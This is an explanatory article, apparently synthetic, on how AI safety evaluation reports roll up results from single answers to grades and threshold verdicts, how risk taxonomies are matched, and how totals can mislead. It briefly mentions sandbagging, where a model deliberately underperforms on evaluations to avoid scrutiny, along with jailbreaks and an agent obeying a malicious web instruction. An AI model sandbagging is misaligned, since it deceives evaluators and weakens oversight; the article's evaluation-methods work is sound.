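# Coarse and fine risk categories in AI evaluation reports, and what results at one level show about another

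## The levels of detail in an AI evaluation report

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI model questions, requests or tasks and score what it does. Safety evaluations test for behaviour or skills that could lead to harm, such as giving out instructions for a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run them before releasing a model, and outside groups run them too. Both publish reports that buyers, governments and other researchers rely on.

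AI evaluation reports may give results at several levels of detail: single answers, rates for narrow topics, rates for broad categories of risk, one score or grade for the whole model, or only a verdict on whether the model is dangerous in some field. Results are fine if they are divided into many narrow groups and coarse if they are divided into a few broad ones. Evaluators build the coarser levels from the finer ones and leave out some information each time. Using a result at one level to learn about another therefore requires an inference, and some of these inferences are bad.

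### The example report

The example report is an invented set of results. In it, an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,200 prompts meant to draw unsafe answers, with 100 prompts in each of 12 risk categories. Each category is split into 4 subcategories of 25 prompts. The evaluator finds 24 unsafe answers. Twelve are in the nonviolent crime category, whose subcategories are fraud, theft, drug dealing and hacking, and all twelve are answers to fraud prompts. The other twelve are spread across the remaining 11 categories.

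The unsafe rate is the share of answers that break the test's safety rules. It is 2% for the whole test (24 of 1,200 answers), 12% for nonviolent crime (12 of 100), and 48% for fraud (12 of 25).

All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. The 12% doesn't describe any part of its category, because the chatbot gave unsafe answers to about half of the fraud prompts and to none of the 75 others. The 2% has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the unsafe rate outside fraud is about 1%.

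### From a single answer to a verdict

Each level has its own inputs and its own losses.

| Level | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item: one prompt, question or task, with its scored result | The model's full answer and a scoring rule | A mark, such as safe or unsafe | The content of the answer and how bad it was |
| Subcategory | The marks for items on one narrow topic | A rate (fraud: 48%) | Which prompts drew the unsafe answers |
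| Category | The marks for all items under a broad heading | A rate (nonviolent crime: 12%) | Where in the category the unsafe answers cluster |
| Whole test | All the marks, or all the category rates | One rate (2%) | Which categories did badly |
| Index or grade | One or more test scores and a rule for combining or banding them | A number, or a word such as "Good" | Which test moved the number, or how near the score was to the next band |
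| Threshold finding | Test results and a judgement about what they mean | Yes or no: the model has reached a defined level of danger | The margin, and any disagreement among the tests |

Even the lowest level is a summary. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagSafe, a safety test from the Chinese company Tencent that records how each answer got its mark. For each prompt, a language model writes a checklist of the particular harms an answer might contain, 4.5 on average, with exemptions for things like neutral discussion of concepts. The same model then judges the answer, marking it unsafe if it contains at least one harm on the list and no exemption applies.

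One DiagSafe prompt asked for a warm, humorous account of cream-gas canisters, including how it feels to inhale the gas and how to make it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasure with too little warning. MiniMax-M3 also described the pleasure, and added production steps and ways to obtain the gas. Each counts as one unsafe answer in the unsafe rate, although the second would be more useful to someone who wanted to try the gas.

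The next level up needs a taxonomy, an ordered list of categories and subcategories. DiagSafe has 84 narrow labels grouped into 34 broader categories, which are grouped into 11 still broader ones. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 categories with 1,000 prompts in each. Its categories are assigned to prompts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, ask their human annotators only whether an answer is unacceptable under any of the 12 categories. The annotators don't have to decide which. An answer to a privacy prompt can therefore fail for being hateful, and the annotation will not record that as the reason.

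Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that an average over a whole test depends on the characteristics of the test items as well as on the system. If the evaluator in the example report had written 100 fraud prompts instead of 25, and the chatbot had failed them at the same 48%, there would be 60 unsafe answers out of 1,275. The overall rate would be 4.7%, even though the chatbot was the same.

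A grade shows even less of the mix than a rate does, because it replaces a range of rates with one word. AILuminate has five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and two models at opposite ends of a grade's range get the same grade. A threshold finding is less detailed still, since it has only two possible values.

### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

Two figures at the same level of detail can measure different kinds of thing, so a reader has to keep track of what each figure measures as well as its level.

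A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment mandated by the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses "capability" for the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists capabilities such as offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and propensities such as discriminatory bias, lawlessness and a tendency to "hallucinate".

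The 48% on fraud and the 0% on theft in the example report are mainly measures of propensity, which is what the chatbot tends to do when given prompts like these. Despite the 0%, the chatbot may know a lot that would help a thief and refuse to share it, in which case a user who gets around the refusal gets the help.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Under this distinction, a failed test would count as a failure of performance.

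The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as a model performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A model that scores poorly may therefore still have the capability being tested.

Testers of dangerous capabilities look for the best performance they can get from the model. The European Commission asks developers to match what a malicious user could get out of the model, for example by giving it tools, more computing power or extra training. Testers of propensities usually want to see how the model ordinarily behaves instead.

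Capabilities and propensities also need different statistical models. In the standard model of a capability test, more ability makes success more likely on every item. Romero and colleagues use a model that allows for both too much and too little of a propensity. Each item has a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and, other things aside, the system does the right thing if its propensity falls between them. For example, trading assistants with very low and very high risk aversion fail different items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tests this approach on four propensities, including risk aversion, and reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. The experimenters created those differences by prompting models to behave at set levels, so the result is better supported for tendencies induced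 by a prompt than for those a model has on release.

Hazard and risk are terms from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the same definition of risk to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards. In an example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model that produces biased text, harming some groups and favouring others, and the assessor rates its severity and likelihood separately. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential ones.

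Most safety tests use categories of hazard. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. The 48% for fraud therefore does not mean there is a 48% chance that somebody loses money. The evaluator chose the prompts, and real users may rarely send anything like them. A fraudster would also have to get a usable answer, act on it and succeed. The percentage also does not measure severity, and one unsafe answer about a nerve agent could matter more than all twelve about fraud.

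A single report may give dozens of rates for one subject and only a yes or no for another. Bad tendencies often appear in some situations and not others, and each situation may need its own fix, so detailed results are useful. A dangerous capability usually bears on one decision, whether to release the model and with what safeguards, so a yes or no can be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Under the European Commission's code, developers similarly define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. Those estimates can be as coarse as the word "moderate".

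### Who uses which level

A buyer choosing among chatbots will probably start with the grade. Ghosh and colleagues intend the grade for non-experts and provide the category results for experts, because different deployments have different hazards. A bank that bought the chatbot in the example report because of its 2% result would have missed the category figure most relevant to it. For a children's app, the important row might be sexual content, which AILuminate treats as a hazard only in some contexts and lets assessors leave out.

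A developer repairing the model needs to know which subcategory the failures fall into, and then needs to see the individual items. An engineer can tell from an overall rate of 2% that something is wrong, and may find out what it is by reading the twelve fraud answers. Li and colleagues complain that plain safe-or-unsafe labels don't give developers insight they can act on. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), argues similarly for diagnosing the source of each failure.

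Finer labels are harder to get right, though. In the *AgentDoG* tests, the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Pro identified the source of the risk correctly in only 36.8% of cases, while a small model trained specifically on such labels did so in 82.0%. A developer who trusts the labels without reading the cases could fix the wrong thing.

To apply a rule, a regulator needs a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable, and checking that verdict takes more detailed material. The European Commission's code has developers give the EU's AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples show an official what the test looked like, but five random answers from the example report would include an unsafe one only about one time in ten. The regulator therefore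 depends on the breakdown to find a cluster of failures.

A researcher testing a claim may need every level of detail. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) separate a study's findings from the inferences people draw from them, and ask for a justification of each. For example, someone might infer that "the chatbot is safe enough for customer service" from the finding that "the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts". To test that inference, a researcher would want the results for each test item, which Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* should be published.

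### Inference downwards and upwards

A total does not show how results vary among its parts. A reader who sees only the 2% cannot tell whether the unsafe answers are clustered in fraud or scattered evenly, with one for every two subcategories. Real results can be as uneven as the fraud cluster. Burnell and colleagues cite a system for classifying faces as male or female that was right 90% of the time overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current AI systems "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, which is a reason to expect more totals made up of such uneven results.

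To calculate the overall 2% from the 48% for fraud, a reader also needs the other results and the number of prompts behind each. Some overall conclusions are harder to reach than an average. A model that can do every step of a cyberattack separately may not be able to carry out the whole attack. Whether twelve unsafe answers about fraud make the chatbot dangerous depends on how usable the answers were, who would ask for them and how much damage those people could do. The evaluator measured none of these.

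## How risk categories are drawn and matched across different lists

The example report's 12% figure for nonviolent crime results from the evaluator's decision to group fraud, theft, drug dealing and hacking together. If fraud had been a separate category, the same 1,200 answers would have given a figure of 48% for fraud, and no category would have been at 12%. Evaluators group risks differently, so anyone comparing two reports first has to work out which categories correspond.

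### Where the categories come from

Some taxonomies come from laws and company rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains how researchers built one, called AIR 2024, in three steps. They first collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They looked for government policies with at least some binding restrictions and company policies that list forbidden uses. They left out Microsoft and Amazon, among others, because those companies' policies were too general to add any categories.

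Next they read every line, extracted each risk, and reworded the risks so that each had one name throughout. For example, OpenAI's usage policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models barred misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas and the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks shared by both policies. Accounting and government services appeared only in Google's policy, so they made each a separate category.

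Finally, the researchers grouped the risks from the bottom up. They put the kinds of advice into "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category joined "automated decision making" and "autonomous unsafe operation of systems" under "operational misuses", which in turn went under "system and operational risks". The full list has 314 narrow categories, grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 broader ones. They sorted the risks by hand because they worried that a language model would invent things.

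A list made this way reflects the concerns of whoever wrote the documents. Some of AIR's categories come from Chinese rules against things like "undermining national unity", and the researchers say that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. A model that scores badly in such a category isn't necessarily worse. The documents also change. OpenAI's 2024 policy was more general than its 2023 one, and the researchers call their list a work in progress.

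Other taxonomies come from earlier tests. In *SORRY-BENCH*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) started with the categories of ten existing datasets and broke up the vague ones, so that "illegal activities" became fraud, animal-related crimes and so on. They had GPT-4 sort the datasets' prompts into the new categories. Four of the researchers read every prompt that didn't fit and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes. The final list has 44 categories in 4 domains.

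The sorting also showed that the older datasets covered risks unevenly. Together, they had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, so an average over all their prompts would mostly have reflected the popular topics. Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts until every category had ten. Their method would probably have missed any risk that none of the ten datasets tested.

A working group chose AILuminate's 12 hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a list simple enough for industry, academia and civil society to adopt. They sort the hazards into three groups: physical, nonphysical and dependent on context. Each of the 12 hazards has a written rule for which answers are acceptable.

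The shortest lists are in developers' frontier safety frameworks, which tie decisions about releasing a model to its capabilities in a few high-risk areas, such as biology and cyberattacks. The AIR researchers left these frameworks out because they were collecting uses that companies forbid. Because the frameworks focus on capabilities, they are hard to match with the other lists even where the topics look alike. AILuminate's "indiscriminate weapons" category covers biological weapons, but a score there mostly measures a chatbot's propensity to refuse to help, while a framework's biology domain concerns the model's capability.

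### Lists that sort by different things

Two lists can cover the same events and still have no categories in common, because one may sort them by source and the other by harm. *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, has three sets of labels: 8 for where a risk came from, 14 for how the agent went wrong, and 10 for the harm that followed. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page and leaks a customer's bank details gets a label from each set, but many lists use only one of these three kinds of label.

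IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by whether they originate in the model's inputs, its use, its outputs, or outside the technology. It has an entry for jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions), but AILuminate has no such category. AILuminate's evaluators would file a jailbreak that asks for help with fraud under nonviolent crimes, and one that asks for a nerve agent under indiscriminate weapons. A jailbreaking score therefore can't serve as a score for any single AILuminate hazard.

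The AI Risk Atlas, by Bagehorn and colleagues, links its entries to those in other lists, in a format that software can read. Its entry for hallucination, where a model produces false content, is linked to "confabulation" in a framework from the US standards agency NIST and to "overreliance" in a list from the software-security group OWASP. Confabulation is nearly a synonym, but overreliance means that a person trusts a model too much, and the Atlas has a separate entry for it. The links are useful for finding relevant tests, but they don't justify reporting a hallucination rate as an overreliance rate.

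Even categories with the same name may have different rules. AILuminate accepts legal or financial advice if the answer includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. SORRY-Bench counts an answer as a failure if it gives substantial help with the request, even with warnings. The same answer to the same legal question can pass one test and fail the other. Xie and colleagues found that only one of more than 50 models, Gemini-1.5-flash, consistently refused requests for legal advice. Many of the others might have passed under AILuminate's rule.

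### Measuring one list against another

The simplest use of a mapping is to find what a test leaves out. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared three leading tests of the time with AIR's 45 third-level categories. HEx-PHI covered 23 of them, HarmBench 12, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier tests, 32. All three missed automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, and non-consensual nudity. The researchers used the third level because they thought the broader levels were too vague to compare meaningfully and the 314 narrow categories too detailed to match accurately.

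These figures describe tests from 2024 and depend on the list used for comparison. HarmBench concentrated on catastrophic risks, so its low coverage may only reflect a narrower purpose. The same project produced the list, the comparison and a new test to fill the gaps, although the gaps are easy to check. A category counted as covered may still have very few prompts.

Newer mappings use other target lists. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, mapped safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French to six kinds of harm. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Some of the datasets fitted the six categories badly. One sorts speech by how extreme it is, as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, so its labels give little information about topic.

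Onuoha and colleagues also found a careful Swahili test, with native reviewers, that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information but none of their six categories. The statement "Swahili safety has been evaluated" could be true of that test, but a developer who read it could still know nothing about self-harm risks.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, matches the categories of several datasets to the closest MLCommons hazard, with a manual review of each match. Categories with no close match go into "others". One dataset had a separate "microaggression" category, which was mapped to "others (non-harm)", so no hazard rate includes it.

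### When one category splits into two

HarmBench had only seven categories of its own but covered 12 of AIR's, so at least one of the seven must have matched more than one AIR category. This is common when the second list is finer, and it makes scores hard to translate from one list to the other.

Suppose a reader wants to compare the example report with a second report that has no category for nonviolent crime. The second report has "economic crime", which includes fraud and theft, and "other crime", which includes drug dealing and hacking. Each would receive 50 of the 100 nonviolent crime prompts. The 12% figure alone doesn't show how the twelve unsafe answers are divided between the two categories, so the rate for either could be anything from 0% to 24%. The subcategory results show that the rate should be 24% for economic crime and 0% for other crime, so assuming 12% for both would be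 wrong.

That worked because the new boundary ran between subcategories. Now suppose that ten of the 25 fraud prompts ask for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and that the second report counts phishing with hacking. Economic crime now has 40 prompts and other crime has 60. Anywhere from none to all ten of the phishing prompts might have drawn unsafe answers, so the rate could be from 5% to 30% for economic crime and from 0% to 17% for other crime. The subcategory results can't narrow these ranges, so someone has to check the individual items to see how many of the twelve unsafe answers were about phishing.

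A mapping can also leave some of the new categories empty. Kim, An and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *KSAFE-MM* when they adapted MM-SafetyBench, an English-language test that combines text and images, for use in Korean. They matched its 13 categories to their own 11 and added data for the categories that the original test didn't cover.

*DANGERLENS* (2026) matches whole categories, which takes less work than checking each item. Each prompt keeps the category from its original test, and a fixed table converts that category into one of eight broader ones. If an original category mixes two kinds of harm, all its prompts go to the same broader category, so some end up in the wrong one. Because the study compares two conditions using identical prompts with identical labels, these misfiled prompts don't affect the overall difference between the conditions, but they make the breakdown by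 type of harm less reliable.

### The prompt's category and the answer's category

The categories discussed so far classify prompts, although the harm is in the answers. Ghosh and colleagues grade each hazard using only the answers to that hazard's prompts, and they count every unsafe answer as an example of that hazard. They acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, because an answer can fall under a different hazard from its prompt, or under two at once. For example, an answer that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crimes.

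In the example report, suppose three of the twelve unsafe answers to fraud prompts were useless for fraud but revealed somebody's home address. The overall rate would still be 2%, but the fraud rate would overstate how often the chatbot helped with fraud, and the privacy rate would leave out three privacy failures. If the evaluator moved the three answers to privacy, the privacy rate would no longer be a share of the 100 privacy prompts. The evaluator would then need to check all 1,200 answers for privacy failures, because any of them could have contained one.

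*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a Microsoft study by Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), gives some idea of how often the two categories differ. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence at different levels of severity, including safe ones. The researchers sent 289 to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1, with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated each prompt and each answer separately for severity, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high), in all four categories.

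The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The researchers also calculated persistence and drift for each category. Persistence is the share of harmful prompts whose answers were also harmful in that category. Drift is the share of harmful answers whose prompts were safe in that category.

| Category | Persistence | Drift |
|---|---|---|
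| Hate | 24 of 329 prompts (7.3%) | 13 of 37 answers (35.1%) |
| Self-harm | 12 of 106 prompts (11.3%) | 6 of 18 answers (33.3%) |
| Sexual content | 47 of 189 prompts (24.9%) | 11 of 58 answers (19.0%) |
| Violence | 19 of 230 prompts (8.3%) | 14 of 33 answers (42.4%) |

Most of the drift came from prompts that were safe in all four categories, not from one harmful category leading to another, so the drift figures are less of a problem for sorting answers by their prompts' categories than they seem. For example, one prompt stated only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument of early modern Europe. The model added a description of how it crushed fingers, which the annotators marked as medium-severity violence.

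The study's counts give a range for how often a harmful prompt drew harm of a different kind. The table contains 44 cases of drift. Between 32 and 37 of them came from prompts that were safe in every category. These prompts led to 32 harmful answers, a few of which were harmful in more than one category. In the remaining 7 to 12 cases, the prompt was harmful in some other category. Those cases make up roughly 6% to 11% of all the harmful labels on answers to harmful prompts.

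This last range is the relevant one for a test like AILuminate, whose prompts are all meant to draw out hazards. It suggests that the prompt's category is right about nine times in ten. The true figure for AILuminate could well be lower, since 12 categories have more boundaries between them than four, and the estimate is based on at most a dozen cases.

Ghosh and colleagues list sorting answers by their actual hazard as a possible improvement. This would require labelling answers accurately, which the Microsoft study suggests is much harder than labelling prompts. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as an automatic grader. On prompts, it caught 92% of the harmful labels, and 82% of the harmful labels it assigned were correct. On answers, it caught 48%, and only 23% of those it assigned were correct. Part of the reason is that harmful answers were rare, so even a modest number of false alarms outnumbered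 the correct labels. A specialised grader might do better, but re-sorting answers with a grader like GPT-5 could easily add more errors than it removed.

### How fine the categories should be

The best argument for finer categories is that broad ones hide differences that matter. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and found that the models refused hate speech prompts more consistently than any other kind. Within hate speech, all of them mostly refused prompts attacking people over their age, but many often complied with prompts about gender, occupation or genetic information. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing requests for medical advice than for legal advice, although AIR puts both in the same third-level category.

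Finer categories also let people choose the rules that apply to them. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany and is often constitutionally protected in the United States, so a single score for "illegal activity" doesn't mean the same thing in both countries. With separate categories, a company can ignore the ones it considers acceptable.

*HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released filter that screens prompts before they reach a model, divides risks much more finely, into 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. The filter's developers argue that the roughly 9 to 14 categories of earlier open filters make it hard to cover rare cases or diagnose failures. They used the subcategories mainly to generate training examples, including a harmless counterpart for each harmful topic. Very fine categories work well for this because an example near a boundary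 is still useful for training even if its label is debatable, but a published rate for each subcategory would be much harder to trust.

Broad categories have the advantage of containing more prompts. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, while AIR-Bench averages about 18 for each of its 314 narrow categories. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, so a single answer moves a category's rate by ten percentage points. Broad categories should also be easier to tell apart, which is suggested by the trouble a general-purpose model had with AgentDoG's labels. AILuminate can't show how often people would agree on a category, because its annotators don't choose one.

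Detailed categories may make judging more reliable. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate judging instructions for each of the 314 categories, and their automatic judge reached a kappa of 0.86 with human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. They compare this with 0.69 for an earlier test that used one set of instructions for everything. The two tests had different prompts, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. The judges were also deciding whether a model had refused, with the category already given, which is easier than choosing which of 314 categories an answer belongs in.

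An evaluator can use different levels of category for different tasks. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of text and images, used 55 narrow classes to find varied material and 15 broad categories as its published labels. This provides much of the coverage of a fine list without asking readers to rely on dozens of categories with few items in each. However, the published data is harder to match to a different list, because 15 labels give far less detail than 55. An evaluator who keeps the narrow label attached to each item can report the broad rates and still let others regroup the results.

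## What an overall score shows about its parts

Many reports give an overall score with little or no breakdown. A reader who cares about one kind of risk then has to judge what the overall score implies about it. Arithmetic limits the possible scores for that risk, but the limits are often so wide that they rule out nothing. For a better estimate, the reader needs some evidence of how much results differ between parts of the test.

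### The limits a total sets

Suppose one part of a test holds a share w of the items, and the model's unsafe rate on that part is r. Its unsafe rate on all the other items is s. The overall rate, m, is a weighted average of the two:

m = w × r + (1 − w) × s

A reader who knows only m and w can still put limits on r, because s must lie between 0 and 1. If every other answer is safe, s is 0 and r equals m/w, its highest possible value. If every other answer is unsafe, s is 1 and r equals (m − 1 + w)/w, its lowest. A rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so r lies between

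max(0, (m − 1 + w)/w) and min(1, m/w).

In the example report, the overall unsafe rate m is 2%, or 24 unsafe answers to 1,200 prompts. A category has 100 prompts, 1/12 of the total, so its rate could be anything from 0% to 24%, reaching 24% if all the unsafe answers fell in that category. A subcategory has 25 prompts, 1/48 of the total, so its rate could be as high as 96% if all 24 fell there.

An overall unsafe rate puts an upper limit on the rate in a category only if the category's share of the test is larger than the overall rate, so the limits disappear as categories get finer. If AIR-Bench's 314 narrow categories were all the same size, each would hold about 0.3% of the prompts. A model with an overall unsafe rate of 2% could then have any rate from 0% to 100% in any one category, and could even fail every prompt in six of them.

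The lower limit matters for scores that are meant to be high, such as refusal rates. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the two best models on AIR-Bench in 2024, refused 89% of the prompts. That total guarantees at least one refusal only in a part of the test that holds more than 11% of the prompts. If AIR's 45 third-level categories were equal in size, each would hold about 2%. The Claude 3 models did score much lower in one area, refusing fewer than 20% of the requests for advice in regulated industries.

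Each extra figure in a report narrows the range of possible subcategory rates. If the nonviolent crime category has a rate of 12%, none of its subcategories can have a rate above 48%, which is the rate for fraud. In a category with one unsafe answer in 100, no subcategory can be above 4%. A reader can learn a lot about the 48 subcategories from the 12 category rates, even if the evaluator never publishes the subcategory results.

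The same reasoning applies to comparisons. Suppose a second chatbot takes the test in the example report and has an overall rate of 1%, half that of the first. It could still have a rate of 12% in a category where the first gave no unsafe answers.

These limits apply only to the answers the evaluator collected. The evaluator can be less sure how the chatbot would respond to fraud prompts outside the test, particularly when the test contains only 25.

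### Similar totals, different weaknesses

The limits describe what could happen, while DiagSafe, the Tencent test, gives an idea of how much results differ in practice across its 11 categories and 34 subcategories. Li and colleagues used it to test 11 openly released models on 3,489 prompts, about half in Chinese and half in English. Of these, 2,401 were direct harmful requests or used familiar jailbreak templates. A language model created the other 1,088 by hiding a plain harmful request inside a longer task, such as writing an article from a set of notes. The researchers ran the models without content filters or special instructions, so the results describe the models and not the products built on them.

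The language model Hy3 judged the answers, using a checklist for each prompt. To test its reliability, three safety experts labelled 236 answers without seeing the checklists. Hy3 agreed with the majority of the experts on 95.3% of them, so perhaps one in twenty of its marks is wrong. When it was given only a general instruction to decide whether an answer was harmful, instead of the checklists, it agreed on 87.3%.

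Li and colleagues picked three models with similar overall unsafe rates and compared them category by category. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole test** | 18.6 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| **Crime and violence** | 25.3 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Violent crimes | 18.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| Property and economic crimes | 24.8 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
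| Regulated substances and goods | 22.6 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Incitement, glorification and evasion | 20.7 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| Animal welfare and regulated activities | 39.5 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| **Weapons of mass destruction and explosives** | 16.1 | 18.8 | 13.7 |
| Biological | 19.6 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Chemical | 16.3 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 17.8 | 26.0 | 11.6 |
| Explosives manufacturing | 12.2 | 14.9 | 11.4 |

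The three models were within 0.3 points of each other on crime and violence because their weaknesses offset one another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate on violent crimes, by about 6 to 8 points, and the lowest on animal welfare, by about the same amount (8.3 points at most). The animal welfare subcategory also combines animal abuse with gambling, so a developer would need separate results for each to find out which caused the difference.

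The widest gap was on radiological and nuclear prompts, where the rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the three on weapons overall, but no better than the others on biological weapons.

These gaps probably overstate the typical difference. Li and colleagues highlighted the largest gaps among 34 subcategories, some of which are small, so chance may account for part of the gaps. They also left out a fourth model in the same range, GLM-5.2, which had an overall rate of 20.7%. Adding it would widen the gap on crime and violence from 0.3 points to 1.1 and leave the gaps on animal welfare and nuclear weapons unchanged.

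A comparison between whole categories uses more prompts. Gemma-4-31B had an overall unsafe rate of 27.4%, compared with 18.9% for MiniMax-M3. But in the weapons category, Gemma's rate was only 6.4%, about a third of MiniMax's. A company that used the overall rate to choose a model for a chemistry website would probably pick the worse one for its purpose.

Zeng and colleagues found similarly uneven results in 2024. Besides the weak spots within hate speech, they found one in self-harm, another category that models usually refused. Models were less likely to refuse prompts about cutting than prompts about suicide or eating disorders. Some gaps were specific to one model. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but not requests for political advertisements. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually refused to make automated decisions about people, but refused less often when the decision was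 about eligibility for education. All these models are now old, and their particular gaps are little evidence about current models, but the DiagSafe results suggest that the general pattern has lasted.

### When the total reverses the order

A total can also be misleading about which of two models is safer. Suppose one evaluator tests model A and another tests model B, each with 1,000 prompts. Some prompts are ordinary requests, and others are adversarial, written to get around the model's safeguards.

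| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10 unsafe of 500 (2%) | 49 unsafe of 980 (5%) |
| Adversarial prompts | 200 unsafe of 500 (40%) | 10 unsafe of 20 (50%) |
| All prompts | 210 unsafe of 1,000 (21.0%) | 59 unsafe of 1,000 (5.9%) |

Model B does worse than model A on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, but its overall rate is less than a third of model A's. This is because half of model A's prompts were adversarial, compared with 2% of model B's, and adversarial prompts are much harder for both models.

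In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in the underlying groups, and may even be its opposite (Lerman, 2017, *Computational Social Scientist Beware*). The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives figures for six departments. Together they admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women, yet four of the six admitted a larger share of women than of men. About 93% of the women had applied to the four departments hardest to get into, compared with 49% of the men. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates for men and women, about 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in.

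The same correction works for the two models. With an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts, model A's rate would be 21% (the average of 2% and 40%) and model B's would be 27.5% (the average of 5% and 50%). Model B's rate would be higher with any mix, as long as both models get the same one. If a share p of the prompts is adversarial, the gap is 3 + 7p percentage points.

Simpson's paradox can reverse the order of two models only if the mix of prompts they answered differs. The mix can differ when human testers adapt their attacks to each model, when two reports use different versions of a test, or when companies calculate rates from their own users' conversations. It can also differ if an evaluator drops the items that a model failed to answer, because one model may skip more of the hard ones than another.

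If model B's 1,000 prompts in the example were a random sample of what its customers send, the overall rate of 5.9% is a fair estimate of how often those customers get an unsafe answer. But a company that moved its own customers from model A to model B because of that figure would get more unsafe answers than before.

Even when every model gets the same prompts, the mix of prompt types can determine which model ranks higher if each does better on a different type. When Li and colleagues later tested several newer models on DiagSafe, Hy4-Preview had an overall unsafe rate of 11.9% and GLM-5.3 had 13.1%. Hy4-Preview did better on direct requests and familiar jailbreaks (3.9% against 9.5%) but worse on hidden requests (30.6% against 20.9%). Hidden requests make up 31% of the test. If they made up more than about 37%, GLM-5.3 would have the lower overall rate. Neither model is safer in general,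 so a buyer would have to consider which kind of prompt its users are likely to send.

Trends can mislead in the same way. Lerman cites a study of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, in which answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best across all sessions. But among sessions of the same length, later answers were less likely to be accepted. The overall trend pointed the other way because people who had long sessions wrote better answers on the whole, and only they had late answers.

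Tests of long conversations have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that the unsafe rate rises with each turn, and they suggest that earlier turns gradually make a model less willing to refuse. They may be right, but their conversations vary in length, so the results for the last turns come only from the longest conversations, which could have been more harmful from the start. Comparing conversations of equal length would separate the two explanations.

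Lerman also proposes a check that would work here. An analyst would randomly shuffle the safe and unsafe marks among the turns within each conversation, which removes any real effect of turn order. If the unsafe rate still rose from turn to turn across the pooled conversations, the rise would have to come from the mix of conversations.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

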